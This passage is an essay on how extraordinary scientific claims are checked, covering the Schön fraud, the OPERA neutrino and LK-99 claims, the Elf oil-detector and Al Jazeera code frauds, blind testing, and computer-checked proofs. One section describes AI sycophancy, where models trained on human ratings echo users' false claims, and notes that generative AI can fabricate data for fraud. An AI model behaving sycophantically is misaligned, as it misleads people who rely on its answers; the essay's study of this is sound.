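In the spring of 2002 two Bell Labs researchers, Julia Hsu and Lynn Loo, noticed the same plot in two of Schön's papers. Lydia Sohn at Princeton heard about it and examined the figures with Paul McEuen of Cornell. Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* (2002) reports that they saw curves that matched at both ends of the voltage range, down to each supposedly random wiggle, even though the transistors were made of slightly different materials.

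Two real experiments can produce the same overall curve, but not the same noise. Even if only 20 points were compared, and each had a one-in-ten chance of matching, all 20 would match by luck once in 10²⁰ attempts. That ruled out coincidence but not a clerical error. Schön said he had mixed up his figures, and he published a correction. Then McEuen found the same noise in a third paper, about a different material. He and Sohn soon had suspicious figures from six papers, and Schön was the only author they all shared.

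Checking the papers for duplicated data was much faster and cheaper than trying to repeat the experiments. Sohn recalled that she and McEuen had found disturbing duplications in one late night, after other physicists had spent two years and millions of dollars on experiments. Natelson had been trying to reproduce the superconducting plastic and had never noticed that the paper reporting it contained a duplicated curve. The physicist Richard Friend told Farrar that two years was a reasonable time to suspend disbelief about a breakthrough. That may be fair for replication, but nobody needed to wait that long to ask for the raw data.

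### The Beasley committee

Bell Labs appointed five investigators in May 2002, led by Malcolm Beasley of Stanford. One worked at Bell Labs and another at a company that Lucent had spun off. Beasley argued that members with such ties helped the others understand the institution.

For the *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*, Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002) selected 24 allegations for detailed study, sent questionnaires to all the co-authors, and interviewed Schön and his three main collaborators. They could not inspect his raw data because he had deleted virtually all of it, reportedly for lack of space on an old computer. They could not test a device either. Schön said that all the working ones had been damaged or thrown away, and the machine in Konstanz no longer produced the remarkable insulator.

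The committee worked from drafts of the papers, some of which still contained the numbers behind the graphs. Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) gives examples of what the committee found. In the paper on superconducting plastic, the measurements at one of the two highest charge densities equalled those at the other multiplied by 3.96, except at a single point. Elsewhere, Schön's figures for the strength of his insulator were so precise that he would have needed 5,000 measurements to obtain them. In a paper on carbon-60, he had drawn much of a curve from a mathematical formula. He told the committee, "I felt that a smoother curve would look much better."

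The committee upheld 16 of the 24 allegations. It found six others troubling but not proven, and two had no clear connection to a publication. Bell Labs fired Schön at once. He admitted mistakes but maintained that he had observed the effects. The committee did not rule on whether the effects were real, because it had no way to tell without data, devices or witnesses.

The committee cleared every co-author of misconduct. None had witnessed any of the most significant results, but no accepted rules required them to. The committee thought most had met their responsibilities and left one case open. *Co-authors should play greater role in ensuring validity of research* (Farrar, 2002) identifies that case as Batlogg's. The committee had asked whether he "took a sufficiently critical stance" before others brought explicit doubts to him. Batlogg conceded that he had trusted Schön too much.

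Goodstein fears that collaborations will fall apart if scientists have to look over each other's shoulders. That is a good argument against policing routine work, but Schön's claims were being discussed for a Nobel prize. Singleton said that if one of his own researchers had produced such results, he would have been in the laboratory that night. One visit to watch a measurement would have taken Batlogg very little effort compared with the effort other groups were making.

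### What an unchecked track record is worth

Bell Labs gave Schön a permanent post after about half a dozen papers. Nobody had confirmed his early results, but they made the later ones easier to believe.

Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for learning from a record, shows the mistake. For someone who starts with no other information, the chance that the next claim is true is

(confirmed claims + 1) / (checked claims + 2)

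If independent laboratories had checked all 74 papers and confirmed them, the rule would give the next one a 99% chance. With none checked, it gives 50%, the same as before he had published anything, because the formula counts only papers that have been checked. For breakthroughs, the starting figure should be much lower.

Batlogg had helped lead the group that won the patent on a famous superconductor. That record was a reason to trust results he had checked himself, but he had not checked Schön's.

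Agreement with theory was also weaker evidence than it looked. Goodstein observes that scientists who fake data always think they know the right answer and want to skip the work of showing it. According to Garisto's article *September 2002* (2022), Schön began as a student in Konstanz by smoothing his data towards accepted values. Referees unknowingly helped him while he was at Bell Labs. According to Kaiser's review, he learned from their reports which further measurements would convince a sceptic, and then supplied them.

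Someone who knows the prediction and is willing to invent data will report a match whether or not the effect is real, so the match is very weak evidence (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). A match is more informative in a blind test, where the claimant does not know the right answer. Kloc could have given Schön unlabelled crystals, some deliberately spoiled, and asked him which ones worked.

Some of what Schön's audience expected turned out to be possible. Natelson writes that other researchers later reached similar charge densities by a different method and made organic crystals in which charge moves much as it does in good inorganic ones. But they found neither superconductivity nor the quantum Hall effect in those crystals.

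### AI systems that produce what people approve of

An AI system can tell people what they expect to hear without intending to deceive anyone. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. Raters who cannot check an answer can only reward it for looking right, so training can favour convincing answers over true ones. The referees' reports had a similar effect on Schön's papers.

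Researchers call an AI model's tendency to please users sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines one form, sycophantic agreement, as echoing a user's false claim when the model would otherwise have given the right answer. It treats this separately from flattery, so a model that has stopped praising its users may still agree with their mistakes. *BrokenMath* (2025) tests for sycophancy in theorem proving, where an expert can take a long time to expose a false proof. Not all false answers are sycophantic. Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, describes a broader class of AI errors that are "incorrect yet superficially plausible".

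These studies don't settle how sycophantic a model is about an open scientific question. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* counts only cases in which the model answers correctly when asked neutrally. This restriction is sensible for an experiment, but it excludes breakthroughs because nobody knows the correct answer yet.

An institution can still measure how much its own wishes affect the AI's answers. The health ministry could ask about the same compounds several times in fresh sessions, sometimes saying it hopes they work and sometimes saying it suspects they do not. If hopeful questions raised the AI's rate of false endorsements from the earlier 5% to 45%, the likelihood ratio would fall from 18 to 2, and an endorsement would be only weak evidence that a compound works.

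This kind of test is much easier to run on an AI than on a person. Schön could put off awkward requests, and he controlled his own records. A developer can log everything a system does and give it hundreds of problems whose answers it has not seen. But the resulting track record applies only to similar work. A system whose proofs have passed a computer's check has earned some trust in mathematics, but not in biology if people have only judged whether its biology answers sounded right.

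AI also weakens the check that caught Schön. Quintanilla's *AI makes fraud scaleable* points out that Schön was exposed because he reused data, whereas a fraudster with generative AI could produce fresh data for every paper. Requests for full data sets would then reveal little. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* reports a test of 13 language models, all of which could be used for academic fraud or junk science, though some were harder to misuse than others. Quintanilla is right about data that the claimant supplies as a file. It is harder to fake a working device in someone else's laboratory or a measurement made in front of a witness, and Bell Labs had not asked Schön for either.

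## Faster-than-light neutrinos and LK-99: two claims settled quickly in the open

Researchers took about two years to expose Schön, but they settled two later claims much faster. In September 2011 a team in Italy reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, and by the following June that team and neighbouring experiments had shown that they did not. In July 2023 a Korean group reported that a material called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature and normal pressure. Within about four weeks, other laboratories had found other explanations for the group's evidence.

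### Sixty nanoseconds

OPERA, the experiment behind the 2011 claim, used a 1,300-tonne detector in an underground laboratory at Gran Sasso in central Italy. It detected neutrinos, particles with almost no mass that pass easily through rock, from a beam made at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. The team built the detector to study how neutrinos change from one type to another, but it could also measure their speed.

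The neutrinos travelled about 730 km, a distance the team had measured to within 20 cm and that light would cover in about 2.4 milliseconds. Atomic clocks at both ends, synchronised by GPS, timed the trip. In *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) found that about 16,000 neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have. Light travels about 18 metres in that time.

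To avoid steering the result, the team analysed the data with old settings from 2006 until they had calibrated every part of the timing system. Those settings made the neutrinos look 1,048.5 nanoseconds early, and the final values removed 987.8 nanoseconds of that. A blind analysis like this prevents wishful thinking, but it does not catch an error in the final values.

CERN's press release of 23 September, *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, was as cautious as its title. OPERA's spokesman, Antonio Ereditato, said that months of checks had found no instrument fault that could explain the result. He declined to interpret it and asked for independent measurements.

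Some of his colleagues thought even this was premature. Physics World's *‘Tension’ emerges within OPERA collaboration* (2011) reports that the team voted on the decision, and that about 10 senior members out of 170 people left their names off the paper. One of them, Caren Hagner of Hamburg University, wanted more internal checks first. "There are so many things that people outside can't check," she said.

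### Why six sigma was not enough

OPERA gave its result a significance of 6 sigma, meaning that it was six times the estimated error. Physics World translates this as a one-in-a-billion chance of a statistical fluke. The calculation combines two kinds of error:

total error = √(6.9² + 7.4²) ≈ 10.1 nanoseconds

significance = 60.7 / 10.1 ≈ 6.0

The 6.9 nanoseconds is statistical error, which comes from chance variation in a limited sample and shrinks as the sample grows. The 7.4 is systematic error, which comes from faults in the equipment or method that push every measurement in the same direction, so more data do not reduce it. The team combined 12 estimates to get 7.4, including 1 nanosecond for the optical fibres at Gran Sasso.

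So the 6 sigma figure accounted only for the systematic errors the team knew about, at the sizes it had estimated. The fibre delay was wrong by 73 nanoseconds. Collecting four times as much data would have halved OPERA's statistical error and raised the significance above 7 sigma, but the answer would have been just as wrong.

Hume's rule of weighing the chance of a strange event against the chance of a mistake applies here too. Suppose there was a one-in-a-million chance that neutrinos travel faster than light by this much, and a 1% chance that such a complicated measurement contained an unnoticed error of this size. The error was then 10,000 times more likely than the discovery, and ruling out a statistical fluke does not change that ratio. The physicist Giovanni Amelino-Camelia told Physics World that experiments had raised many such alarms, and that only a small fraction had led to a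 revolution.

### The tests

Within about a week, two theorists at Boston University had found a problem that required no new measurement. Cohen and Glashow (2011), in *New Constraints on Neutrino Velocities*, calculated that neutrinos moving faster than light would keep emitting pairs of electrons and positrons (the electron's antiparticle), and would lose about three-quarters of their energy each time. At the speed OPERA reported, the energy on arrival would be roughly

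1/(arrival energy)⁵ = 1/(starting energy)⁵ + 1/12.5⁵

with energies in billions of electronvolts (GeV). A neutrino that left CERN with 40 GeV would reach Italy with just under 12.5. But OPERA's own paper had sorted 5,489 neutrinos by energy, and about half had more than 20 GeV.

ICARUS, another experiment at Gran Sasso, looked for the missing energy in data it had already recorded from the same beam. If the neutrinos had travelled faster than light, the data should have contained more than seven million electron–positron pairs. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2011) reported none in *A search for the analogue to Cherenkov radiation by high energy neutrinos*.

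This was strong evidence, but it relied on theory. *Challenges Confronting Superluminal Neutrino Models* (2011) objected that a theoretical argument can only rule out models, and that disproving an experiment requires a failed repeat by another group. That is too strict, because evidence against every plausible explanation of a result is also evidence against the result. However, a discovery that overturned relativity might also have overturned some of Cohen and Glashow's assumptions, and their argument did not indicate where OPERA's mistake was.

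Meanwhile, CERN changed the beam. It normally made neutrinos in pulses 10.5 microseconds long, more than 170 times the effect OPERA was trying to measure. The team could not tell when any one neutrino had set out, so it had to match the shape of the pulse with the pattern of arrivals. Some members suspected an error in this step. From 22 October CERN sent pulses only 3 nanoseconds long, which let OPERA time neutrinos individually. OPERA recorded 20 usable events, and the neutrinos still arrived early.

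The rerun ruled out the statistical method as the cause of the result, but it used the same fibre and clock, so it would have reproduced any error they caused.

ICARUS timed seven neutrinos from the same short pulses. It shared the beam and the GPS link with OPERA, but it had calibrated its own fibre connection to the surface. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012) reports that the neutrinos' travel time differed from that of light by 0.3 nanoseconds, with a total error of about 10 nanoseconds. This small sample was more informative than OPERA's 16,000 neutrinos because OPERA's timing was faulty.

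By the time ICARUS published this in March 2012, OPERA had found the likely cause. In December the team had remeasured how long a time signal took to travel down 8 km of optical fibre to the underground clock. It took 73 nanoseconds longer than the earlier calibration had shown, because of a bad connection. This delay put the clock behind, so it recorded every neutrino as arriving too early. The clock also gained 124 nanoseconds a second, which partly cancelled the delay. Reich (2012), in *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down*, puts the combined error at about 60 nanoseconds.

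Data from a neighbouring detector called LVD confirmed the timing fault. Muons, particles produced by cosmic rays, occasionally pass sideways through a thin part of the mountain and cross both OPERA and LVD, which are 160 metres apart. Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012), in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, compared the two detectors' records of 306 muons. They found that OPERA's clock had shifted by about 73 nanoseconds in August 2008 and had gone back in December 2011, when technicians reconnected the fibre. This check did not depend on the neutrino beam or the distance to CERN. The two teams had been recording the muons since 2007, so they could probably have spotted the first shift before the announcement.

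In May 2012 CERN sent more short pulses, and on 8 June it announced that OPERA, ICARUS, LVD and Borexino had all measured neutrino speeds consistent with the speed of light. ICARUS had narrowed its total error to about 2.5 nanoseconds, according to *Precision measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (2012).

Ereditato and the physics coordinator, Dario Autiero, had resigned at the end of March after a majority of OPERA's board voted against them. Ereditato maintained that it was right to release an uncomfortable result for scrutiny. Hagner had a point, since no outsider could have found the bad connection. But the team had already searched for months without finding it, and a month after the announcement it had a special beam and a neighbouring experiment making the same measurement. If leaders expect to lose their posts for reporting an anomaly in good faith, the next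 team may keep quiet about one, though months of infighting and leaks also contributed to the resignations at OPERA.

### LK-99

Superconductors work only in extreme cold or under enormous pressure, and this was still true when *Physicists Just Set a New World Record For Superconductors* (Irving, 2026) reported the latest advance in July 2026. So the Korean group caused a sensation when it claimed, on 22 July 2023, that its material LK-99 was a superconductor at normal pressure up to about 400 kelvin (127°C). LK-99 was a lead mineral with some of the lead replaced by copper. The group's evidence included a sharp drop in resistance near that temperature and a video of a sample partly levitating over a magnet.

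Unlike Pons and Fleischmann, the LK-99 team also published its recipe. The final step is to bake lanarkite (which contains lead and sulphur) and copper phosphide in a furnace at about 925°C, so anyone with a furnace and a supply of lead compounds could attempt it.

About a week after the claim, Kumar, Karn and Awana (2023) had made LK-99 in New Delhi and found no sign of bulk superconductivity at room temperature (*Synthesis of possible room temperature superconductor LK-99*). In August a Manchester group, Timokhin, Chen and colleagues (2023), found none either (*Synthesis and characterisation of LK-99*). Another Delhi team, Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2023), made a sample that behaved as an insulator and, unlike a superconductor, did not expel a magnetic field (*On the Experimental Evidence for Possible Superconductivity in LK99*).

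Researchers also found out why the original sample had looked like a superconductor, which made it harder for supporters to reply that these laboratories had made bad samples, as cold fusion's defenders still do. The recipe mixes sulphur with copper, so it produces some copper sulphide as an impurity. *First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O* (2023), whose title gives LK-99's chemical formula, reports that copper sulphide changes its crystal structure near 400 kelvin and that its resistivity then falls by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The resistance of a mixture of LK-99 and copper sulphide changed sharply at the temperature the Korean group had reported, but it never reached zero.

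*The characteristics of LK-99 by Cu2S removal using ammonia solution* (2023) describes another group's sample, whose resistance jumped near 380 kelvin. The jump disappeared after the researchers used ammonia to remove the copper sulphide impurity. Utah's cold fusion experiments had lacked this kind of control.

The levitation also had a simple explanation. A superconductor can float free of a magnet, but the samples in the videos kept one edge on it. A thin, weakly ferromagnetic flake will also tilt up with one edge on the magnet, because it lines up with the magnetic field. *Investigation into the nature behind the interesting half levitation behavior* (2023) cites a paper that attributes the effect to ferromagnetism in samples like LK-99.

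On 16 August, 25 days after the claim, *Nature* ran an article headlined "LK-99 isn't a superconductor". Slower work supported that conclusion. In November, *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023) noted that most of the early experiments had been done in haste, but it too traced the anomalies to copper sulphide.

### Why both claims fell quickly

The neutrino claim took nine months to settle and LK-99 took four weeks, probably mostly because LK-99 was easier for outsiders to test. It needed only cheap ingredients, so dozens of outside researchers could work on it at once. The neutrino claim depended on one giant instrument, and the team that ran it found the fault with help from neighbouring experiments.

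In both cases the claimants explained how they got their result. OPERA's paper listed each delay in the experiment's timing system and the error the team allowed for it, so readers could see what the result depended on.

A single failed test could also count against either claim, which was not true of cold fusion. Any detector with a good enough clock could check whether the neutrinos arrived 60 nanoseconds early, and a sample of LK-99 should have had no electrical resistance at room temperature.

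Both groups also had little to gain from being believed before anyone had checked. The Korean researchers could expect fame and perhaps a fortune only if LK-99 worked in other laboratories. OPERA asked for independent measurements, which would cost money but would show whether its result was correct. The University of Utah, by contrast, had asked for a research institute before others had confirmed its cold fusion claim.

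### When repeats mislead

Fast replication also produced false confirmations. *Absence of superconductivity in LK-99 at ambient conditions* (2023) mentions one group that reported superconductivity in LK-99, though only below 110 kelvin (−163°C), and another that reported levitation at room temperature. Some theorists calculated that the material's electronic structure might allow superconductivity.

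When many laboratories test a popular but false claim, a few are likely to confirm it by mistake. If 50 laboratories test it independently, and each has a 5% chance of making this mistake, there is a 92% chance that at least one will confirm it. Any laboratory that does will probably get more attention than the others.

Many of the people who saw LK-99 levitate reported accurately what they saw, having followed the recipe and made the same impure material. OPERA's short-pulse rerun had a similar problem, because it timed new neutrinos with the same fibre as before. Repeating a whole method also repeats its mistakes, so the tests that settled these claims changed the suspect part, by using another detector's clock or a sample without copper sulphide.

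It was also lucky that ICARUS was in the same beam as OPERA. Few instruments of that size have another nearby that can make the same measurement, and building one would take years.

Some methods are also too dangerous to publish for others to test, such as a way to break widely used encryption. For this reason, Google, for example, has tried to prove a result of this kind while keeping the method secret.

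## The oil-detecting aircraft and the Al Jazeera codes: two frauds shielded by state secrecy

Secrecy can also protect a false claim. In the 1970s France's state oil company spent hundreds of millions of francs on a device that its inventors said could detect oil from an aircraft. In 2003 the US government acted on what a software developer said were terrorist messages he had found in Al Jazeera broadcasts. The inventors and the developer would not explain how their methods worked, and officials in both countries treated the claims as matters of national security.

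### The device behind the curtain

Elf Aquitaine signed its first contract for the oil detector in May 1976. The sellers were Alain de Villegas, a Belgian count with an engineering degree, and Aldo Bonassoli, an Italian technician who called himself a professor of nuclear physics. They had two machines. Delta flew in an aircraft and made a noise over oil. Omega then produced images of the deposit from the ground.

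According to AAPG, an association of petroleum geologists, the inventors would not let Elf's engineers examine the equipment. They said it gave off dangerous radiation or was too secret, and when pressed, they threatened to sell it to the Americans. They also said it could find submerged nuclear submarines, which made it a military secret as well as a commercial one.

Elf unconditionally paid 200 million Swiss francs (more than $80 million) at the start. Le Monde (1984) published findings by the Cour des comptes, France's public audit court, on how the payment was approved. Elf's head, Pierre Guillaumat, signed the contract. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, who learned of the project that June, agreed that Elf need not tell its board or the ministries that supervised it. Prime Minister Raymond Barre heard about it in October. The Nation's *Auto Workers and ‘Sniffing Planes’* explains that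 Elf needed him to waive currency controls so the money could leave France.

In the demonstrations, the inventors flew over oil fields that Elf already knew about, and their machine printed maps that closely matched the company's own. AAPG says an informant inside Elf had given the inventors its maps. The auditors say Elf's managers had deliberately handed over what they knew about existing fields and old wells. Either way, the inventors knew the answers in advance, so the match was almost no evidence that the machine worked.

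Drilling at new sites was a fairer test, but slow and expensive. Elf drilled 4,483 metres down in south-western France and found nothing, and the inventors said it had put the well in the wrong place. Another well, in South Africa, took nearly 600 days and cost 100 million francs. The drill pipe stuck about 1,500 metres below the predicted oil, and the inventors said Elf should have gone 200 metres further.

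Two dry wells should have greatly reduced confidence in the detector. Suppose a working detector would find oil 80% of the time and an ordinary exploratory well would find it 10% of the time. Two dry wells in a row would then have a 4% chance if the device worked and an 81% chance if it did not. A manager who had been 90% sure the device worked should have been only about 31% sure after both wells. But anyone who accepted the inventors' excuses for the failures would have learned nothing from them.

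A successful well could also have misled Elf. The auditors said drilling was very costly and could not prove anything. They wondered what would have happened if one well had struck oil by luck, or because the inventors had chosen the site using ordinary geological data. On the same figures, any single well had a 10% chance of making a useless machine appear to work.

Neither well had struck oil by June 1978, when Elf signed a second contract, worth 250 million Swiss francs. This time Barre authorised it in advance, and the French state guaranteed a loan to help pay for it.

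### The bent ruler

Elf's new chairman, Albin Chalandon, had doubts. Its engineers kept asking for the wiring diagrams, which the inventors always said they had mislaid. An electronic tube that the inventors claimed to have modified turned out to be identical to the Japanese manufacturer's standard model. In February 1979 the industry ministry sent in Jules Horowitz, who directed fundamental research at France's atomic energy commission.

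Bonassoli's standard demonstration for newcomers was to put a drawing behind a wall and have Omega show it on its screen. On 24 May 1979 Horowitz asked to see this. The Nation reports that the machine failed twice with other objects before Horowitz suggested a metal ruler. He put the ruler behind the wall himself and bent it into a V without telling Bonassoli, but the screen showed a straight ruler.

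When technicians opened Omega, they found photocopies of the images it had displayed that day. Delta's recorder was connected to a second recorder holding a prerecorded tape that the operator could play whenever he liked.

Horowitz only had to change the correct answer after Bonassoli thought he knew it. He did not need to look inside Omega or know how it worked. Elf could have run the same test in May 1976, before it paid anything.

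Elf cancelled the contract in June 1979. Lobster's *Pinay 2* says Elf recovered only half its money, and AAPG gives estimates of the company's investment ranging from $50 million to $250 million. Le Monde compares the total cost to Elf's entire 1976 profit of 840 million francs.

### Concealed until 1983

The public heard nothing for more than four years. When an auditor, François Giquel, noticed that one item of spending had risen from 3 million francs to nearly 200 million in two years, the president told him that it involved military secrets. Giquel could continue only if he swore secrecy. Elf had recorded payments on its loan as research costs. According to a later French Senate report, it was regrettable that nobody had corrected the figures given to Parliament to account for the hidden spending.

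Giquel's report, dated January 1981, existed in six copies. The head of the audit court, Bernard Beck, destroyed the court's copies around the time he retired in 1982. The satirical weekly *Le Canard enchaîné* broke the story in December 1983, and a new government published the report the next month.

TIME's *France* (1984) reports that Barre said the affair had to stay secret "for defense reasons". His successor, Pierre Mauroy, answered that nobody responsible for defence had ever taken part in the experiments. Mauroy was a political opponent, but his reply is strong. If ministers had believed the device could find submarines, the navy could have hidden one of its own and asked the inventors where it was. After May 1979 there was no working device to protect, and the secrecy mainly spared Elf and the people who had approved the contracts.

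### Codes in a television broadcast

The American case is less well documented because no public audit like Giquel's exists. Most of what is known comes from journalists, who relied on former officials, court papers and a few leaked or undisclosed documents.

In December 2003 the US government raised its terror alert to orange, and several transatlantic flights were cancelled. Six years later the journalist Aram Roston reported in *Playboy* that the alarm had come from Dennis Montgomery, who worked at a small software company in Nevada. Montgomery said the Qatari news network Al Jazeera was unknowingly broadcasting hidden bar codes that gave al-Qaeda its targets. Roston discussed the story in Democracy Now!'s *The Man Who Conned the Pentagon* (2009).

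According to an account reproduced in Isegoria's *Programmer Conned CIA, Pentagon Into Buying Bogus Anti-Terror Code*, Montgomery gave flight numbers, dates and coordinates to an employee of the CIA's science and technology directorate. The employee passed them to the agency's director, George Tenet, who passed them to the White House. The president therefore heard Montgomery's claim from the head of the CIA, although it still rested on Montgomery's word alone. Talking Points Memo's *Bush Admin Raised Terror Alert* says that Montgomery could not explain the technology.

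The link between Montgomery and the flights depends on accounts from former CIA officials, according to the summary in Sports Video Group's *Swindler Duped CIA Over Al-Qaeda Barcode Decoding Scam on Al-Jazeera TV* (2009). *Dubious Deal, Cloaked by National Security Claim* (New York Times, February 2011) also attributes the false alarm to his software and reports that President Bush ordered airliners to turn around over the Atlantic. Harper's' *Code Orange* (2009) adds that the government had no real intercepts or new informants behind the alert.

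Journalists reported that French specialists also examined the broadcasts and found no hidden codes. They could do this without Montgomery's help because anyone could record Al Jazeera. This did not prove him wrong, since a well-hidden message can be very hard to find without the key. But Montgomery said he could read the codes, and he could have answered the French by showing them how to extract one.

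The work continued anyway. The New York Times article says the software led to dead ends over a 2006 plot in Britain, and that counterterrorism officials used it to respond to a bogus Somali plot on the day of President Obama's inauguration in 2009. The Daily Beast's *Computer Nerd Conned U.S. Military* puts the total payments at more than $20 million over eight years. Montgomery insisted that his technology was real, but Steve Crisman, a former business partner, told the Times he had become convinced that it wasn't.

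When Montgomery and his former partners sued each other, the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court if disclosure would harm national security. Techdirt's *US Paid Millions For Bogus (Patented) Intelligence Software* calls this a cover-up. It may have been one, but a trial could also have exposed genuine intelligence methods along with the worthless software. The privilege makes it hard for outsiders to tell which the government was trying to hide.

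### Why nobody tested the claims sooner

The inventors had insisted on strict secrecy clauses, and Le Monde concludes that these led Elf to exclude every scientist capable of judging their methods. However, the president of Gabon and the king of Morocco apparently learned something of the secret.

Elf's own geologists objected to the South African well but had orders to cooperate. The physicists and computer specialists who joined in 1978 had instructions to learn how the process worked, but nobody had asked them to check whether it worked. By contrast, hundreds of outside laboratories checked cold fusion. Two AI companies had good reasons for secrecy when they reported flaws in encryption to governments in 2026, but an institution that agrees to secrecy has to find other critics to replace those the secrecy excludes.

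Urgency made testing seem optional. In France the hurry was mostly artificial, because any oil would still have been there after a proper test. If the inventors had instead sold their machine to an American company that tested it properly, Elf would have saved a great deal of money.

Montgomery's warnings were harder to handle because each came with a date. Suppose that cancelling a flight costs $1 million and an attack would cost $5 billion, not counting the lives lost. Cancelling is then worthwhile if the chance of an attack is more than 1 in 5,000, so the officials who stopped the first flights may have made a reasonable decision on very poor evidence. But that does not excuse the government's failure to test Montgomery in the years that followed, which it could have done between alarms, when no flight was under threat.

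Officials who had approved the claims also had little reason to look closely. In 1978 a proper test could have saved Elf the 250 million Swiss francs of the second contract, but it could also have revealed that Guillaumat had wasted the first 200 million. The auditors believed that he acted in good faith, and he may never have thought of it that way. Two of the managers who judged the first flights, Gilbert Rutman and Paul Alba, stayed closely involved until the end. Unlike Horowitz, who had approved nothing, they were defending their own earlier judgment when they reviewed the evidence.

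Some of this commitment continued after the fraud was exposed. AAPG reports that in July 1980, more than a year after the ruler test, Elf drilled a well in Spain at a location based on one of the aircraft's flights. The well passed through 1,128 metres of volcanic rock and found no oil. The drilling permits, awarded in March 1979, had required a well within two years, which may partly explain why Elf drilled. Alba was still telling the auditors that there might have been "something" in the earliest machines, because Elf had never opened those.

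### N-rays and the blind test

The remedy was well known by 1976. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. The rays supposedly made faint lights look slightly brighter, and other scientists soon reported seeing them too. Blondlot used an aluminium prism to spread the rays, and he measured where they fell by watching for a tiny change in brightness in a darkened room. When the American physicist Robert Wood visited in 1904, he quietly removed the prism during one of these demonstrations, and the measurements went on as before.

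Blondlot was honestly mistaken. He expected to see certain lines brighten, and he saw them brighten. Wood's test worked as well as Horowitz's because a blind test works whether the claimant is dishonest or mistaken. This also makes a blind test easier to ask for, since nobody has to accuse the claimant of fraud.

Elf could have run a larger version like this:

1. Elf and the inventors write down what the device can do, what score counts as a pass and what would excuse a failure. On the day, the inventors confirm that the device is working.
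2. Someone outside the project finds 20 pairs of sites where other companies have drilled, one with oil and one without. The results must be unpublished and absent from Elf's files, and the sites must have no visible rigs. A coin toss decides which site in each pair the aircraft will visit.
3. The pilot receives only the coordinates. Nobody on board knows the answers, so nobody can give them away by accident.
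4. The inventors say "oil" or "no oil" at each site and hand in a signed list before anyone reveals the results.
5. Elf counts every call, including any that the inventors would now like to withdraw.

A blind test would not have required the inventors to open the machine or explain it. They could reasonably refuse an inspection to protect a trade secret, but that reason did not justify refusing a blind test.

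### What luck can do in 20 calls

Someone who guesses has an even chance on each call. The probability of getting exactly *k* of the 20 right is

number of ways to choose *k* calls from 20 / 2²⁰

There are 190 ways to get exactly 18 right, 20 ways to get 19 and one way to get all 20. That makes 211 ways to get at least 18, out of 1,048,576 equally likely outcomes.

| Correct calls out of 20 | Chance of doing at least this well by guessing |
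|---|---|
| 10 | 59% |
| 14 | 5.8% |
| 15 | 2.1% |
| 16 | 0.6% |
| 18 | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 20 | About 1 in a million |

A score of 15 out of 20 is too easy to get by luck if the claimant can try again. Someone who runs the trial ten times and reports only the best result has a 19% chance of scoring 15 or more.

Suppose Elf sets the pass mark at 18. A device that is right 95% of the time would pass 92% of trials, about 4,600 times as often as guessing would. If the chance that anyone had invented an oil-detecting aircraft was 1 in 100,000 beforehand, one pass would raise it to only about 4%, and a second pass with new sites to more than 99%.

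These figures assume that a useless device can pass only by luck. If there is even a 1% chance that the inventors can get the answers, a working device is only about 90 times more likely to pass than a useless one, and a second trial with the same leak adds very little evidence. Keeping the list of sites secret therefore matters more than adding sites.

The coin toss also matters. If nine in ten ordinary exploratory sites are dry and Elf had simply picked 20 such sites, a machine that always reported "no oil" would get at least 18 right 68% of the time.

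The CIA could have adapted this test without knowing whether any codes existed. It could have taken 20 clips in which Montgomery had already reported codes and tossed a coin to decide whether to leave each one alone or re-record it in a way that destroyed any fine pattern in the picture. It could then have asked Montgomery which clips still contained codes. A good score would have needed further checking, because he might have noticed the re-recording. A score near ten, about what guessing would produce, would have been very hard to explain if he could really read the codes.

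## Mathematical proofs by AI: checking what few people can follow

Unlike Elf's oil detector, a published proof has no hidden parts. But a long proof can take a specialist years to read, and only a few specialists may be able to follow it. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved several famous problems, some with proofs that almost nobody could read. But outsiders checked the longest proof within a day, using computer programs that went through it step by step.

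### Two proofs that defeated their referees

In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's pyramid of oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof consisting of about 250 pages of argument and three gigabytes of computer programs and data. A panel of 12 referees worked on it for more than four years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. The journal published it even though the referees said they could not certify all the calculations.

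Hales wanted to remove the remaining doubt, so in 2003 he started a project to rewrite the proof in a form a computer could check completely. He and a large team finished in 2014, and the proof was correct.

Mathematicians still dispute a claimed proof of the abc conjecture. For whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c, the conjecture limits how far c can exceed the product of the different primes that divide any of them. Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted the proof, which runs to more than 500 pages, in 2012. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix visited him in 2018 and concluded that one step, Corollary 3.12, did not follow. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood his theory. A journal from his own institute published the proof in 2021, but most number theorists have not accepted it.

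In June 2026 a presentation from Lean (2026), the organisation behind a widely used program for checking proofs, listed Mochizuki's theory among its projects, without the "completed" label that some others had. A completed computer check would settle the dispute in his favour, but failure to complete one would prove little, because the people translating the proof into code may have run out of time or patience.

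### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The one most mathematicians use is Lean. Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem two_plus_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The statement is 2 + 2 = 4, and the proof is `rfl`, which means that both sides come out the same once Lean applies the definitions. Lean builds the whole numbers by starting at 0 and repeatedly adding 1. It defines addition by two rules:

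a + 0 = a

a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1

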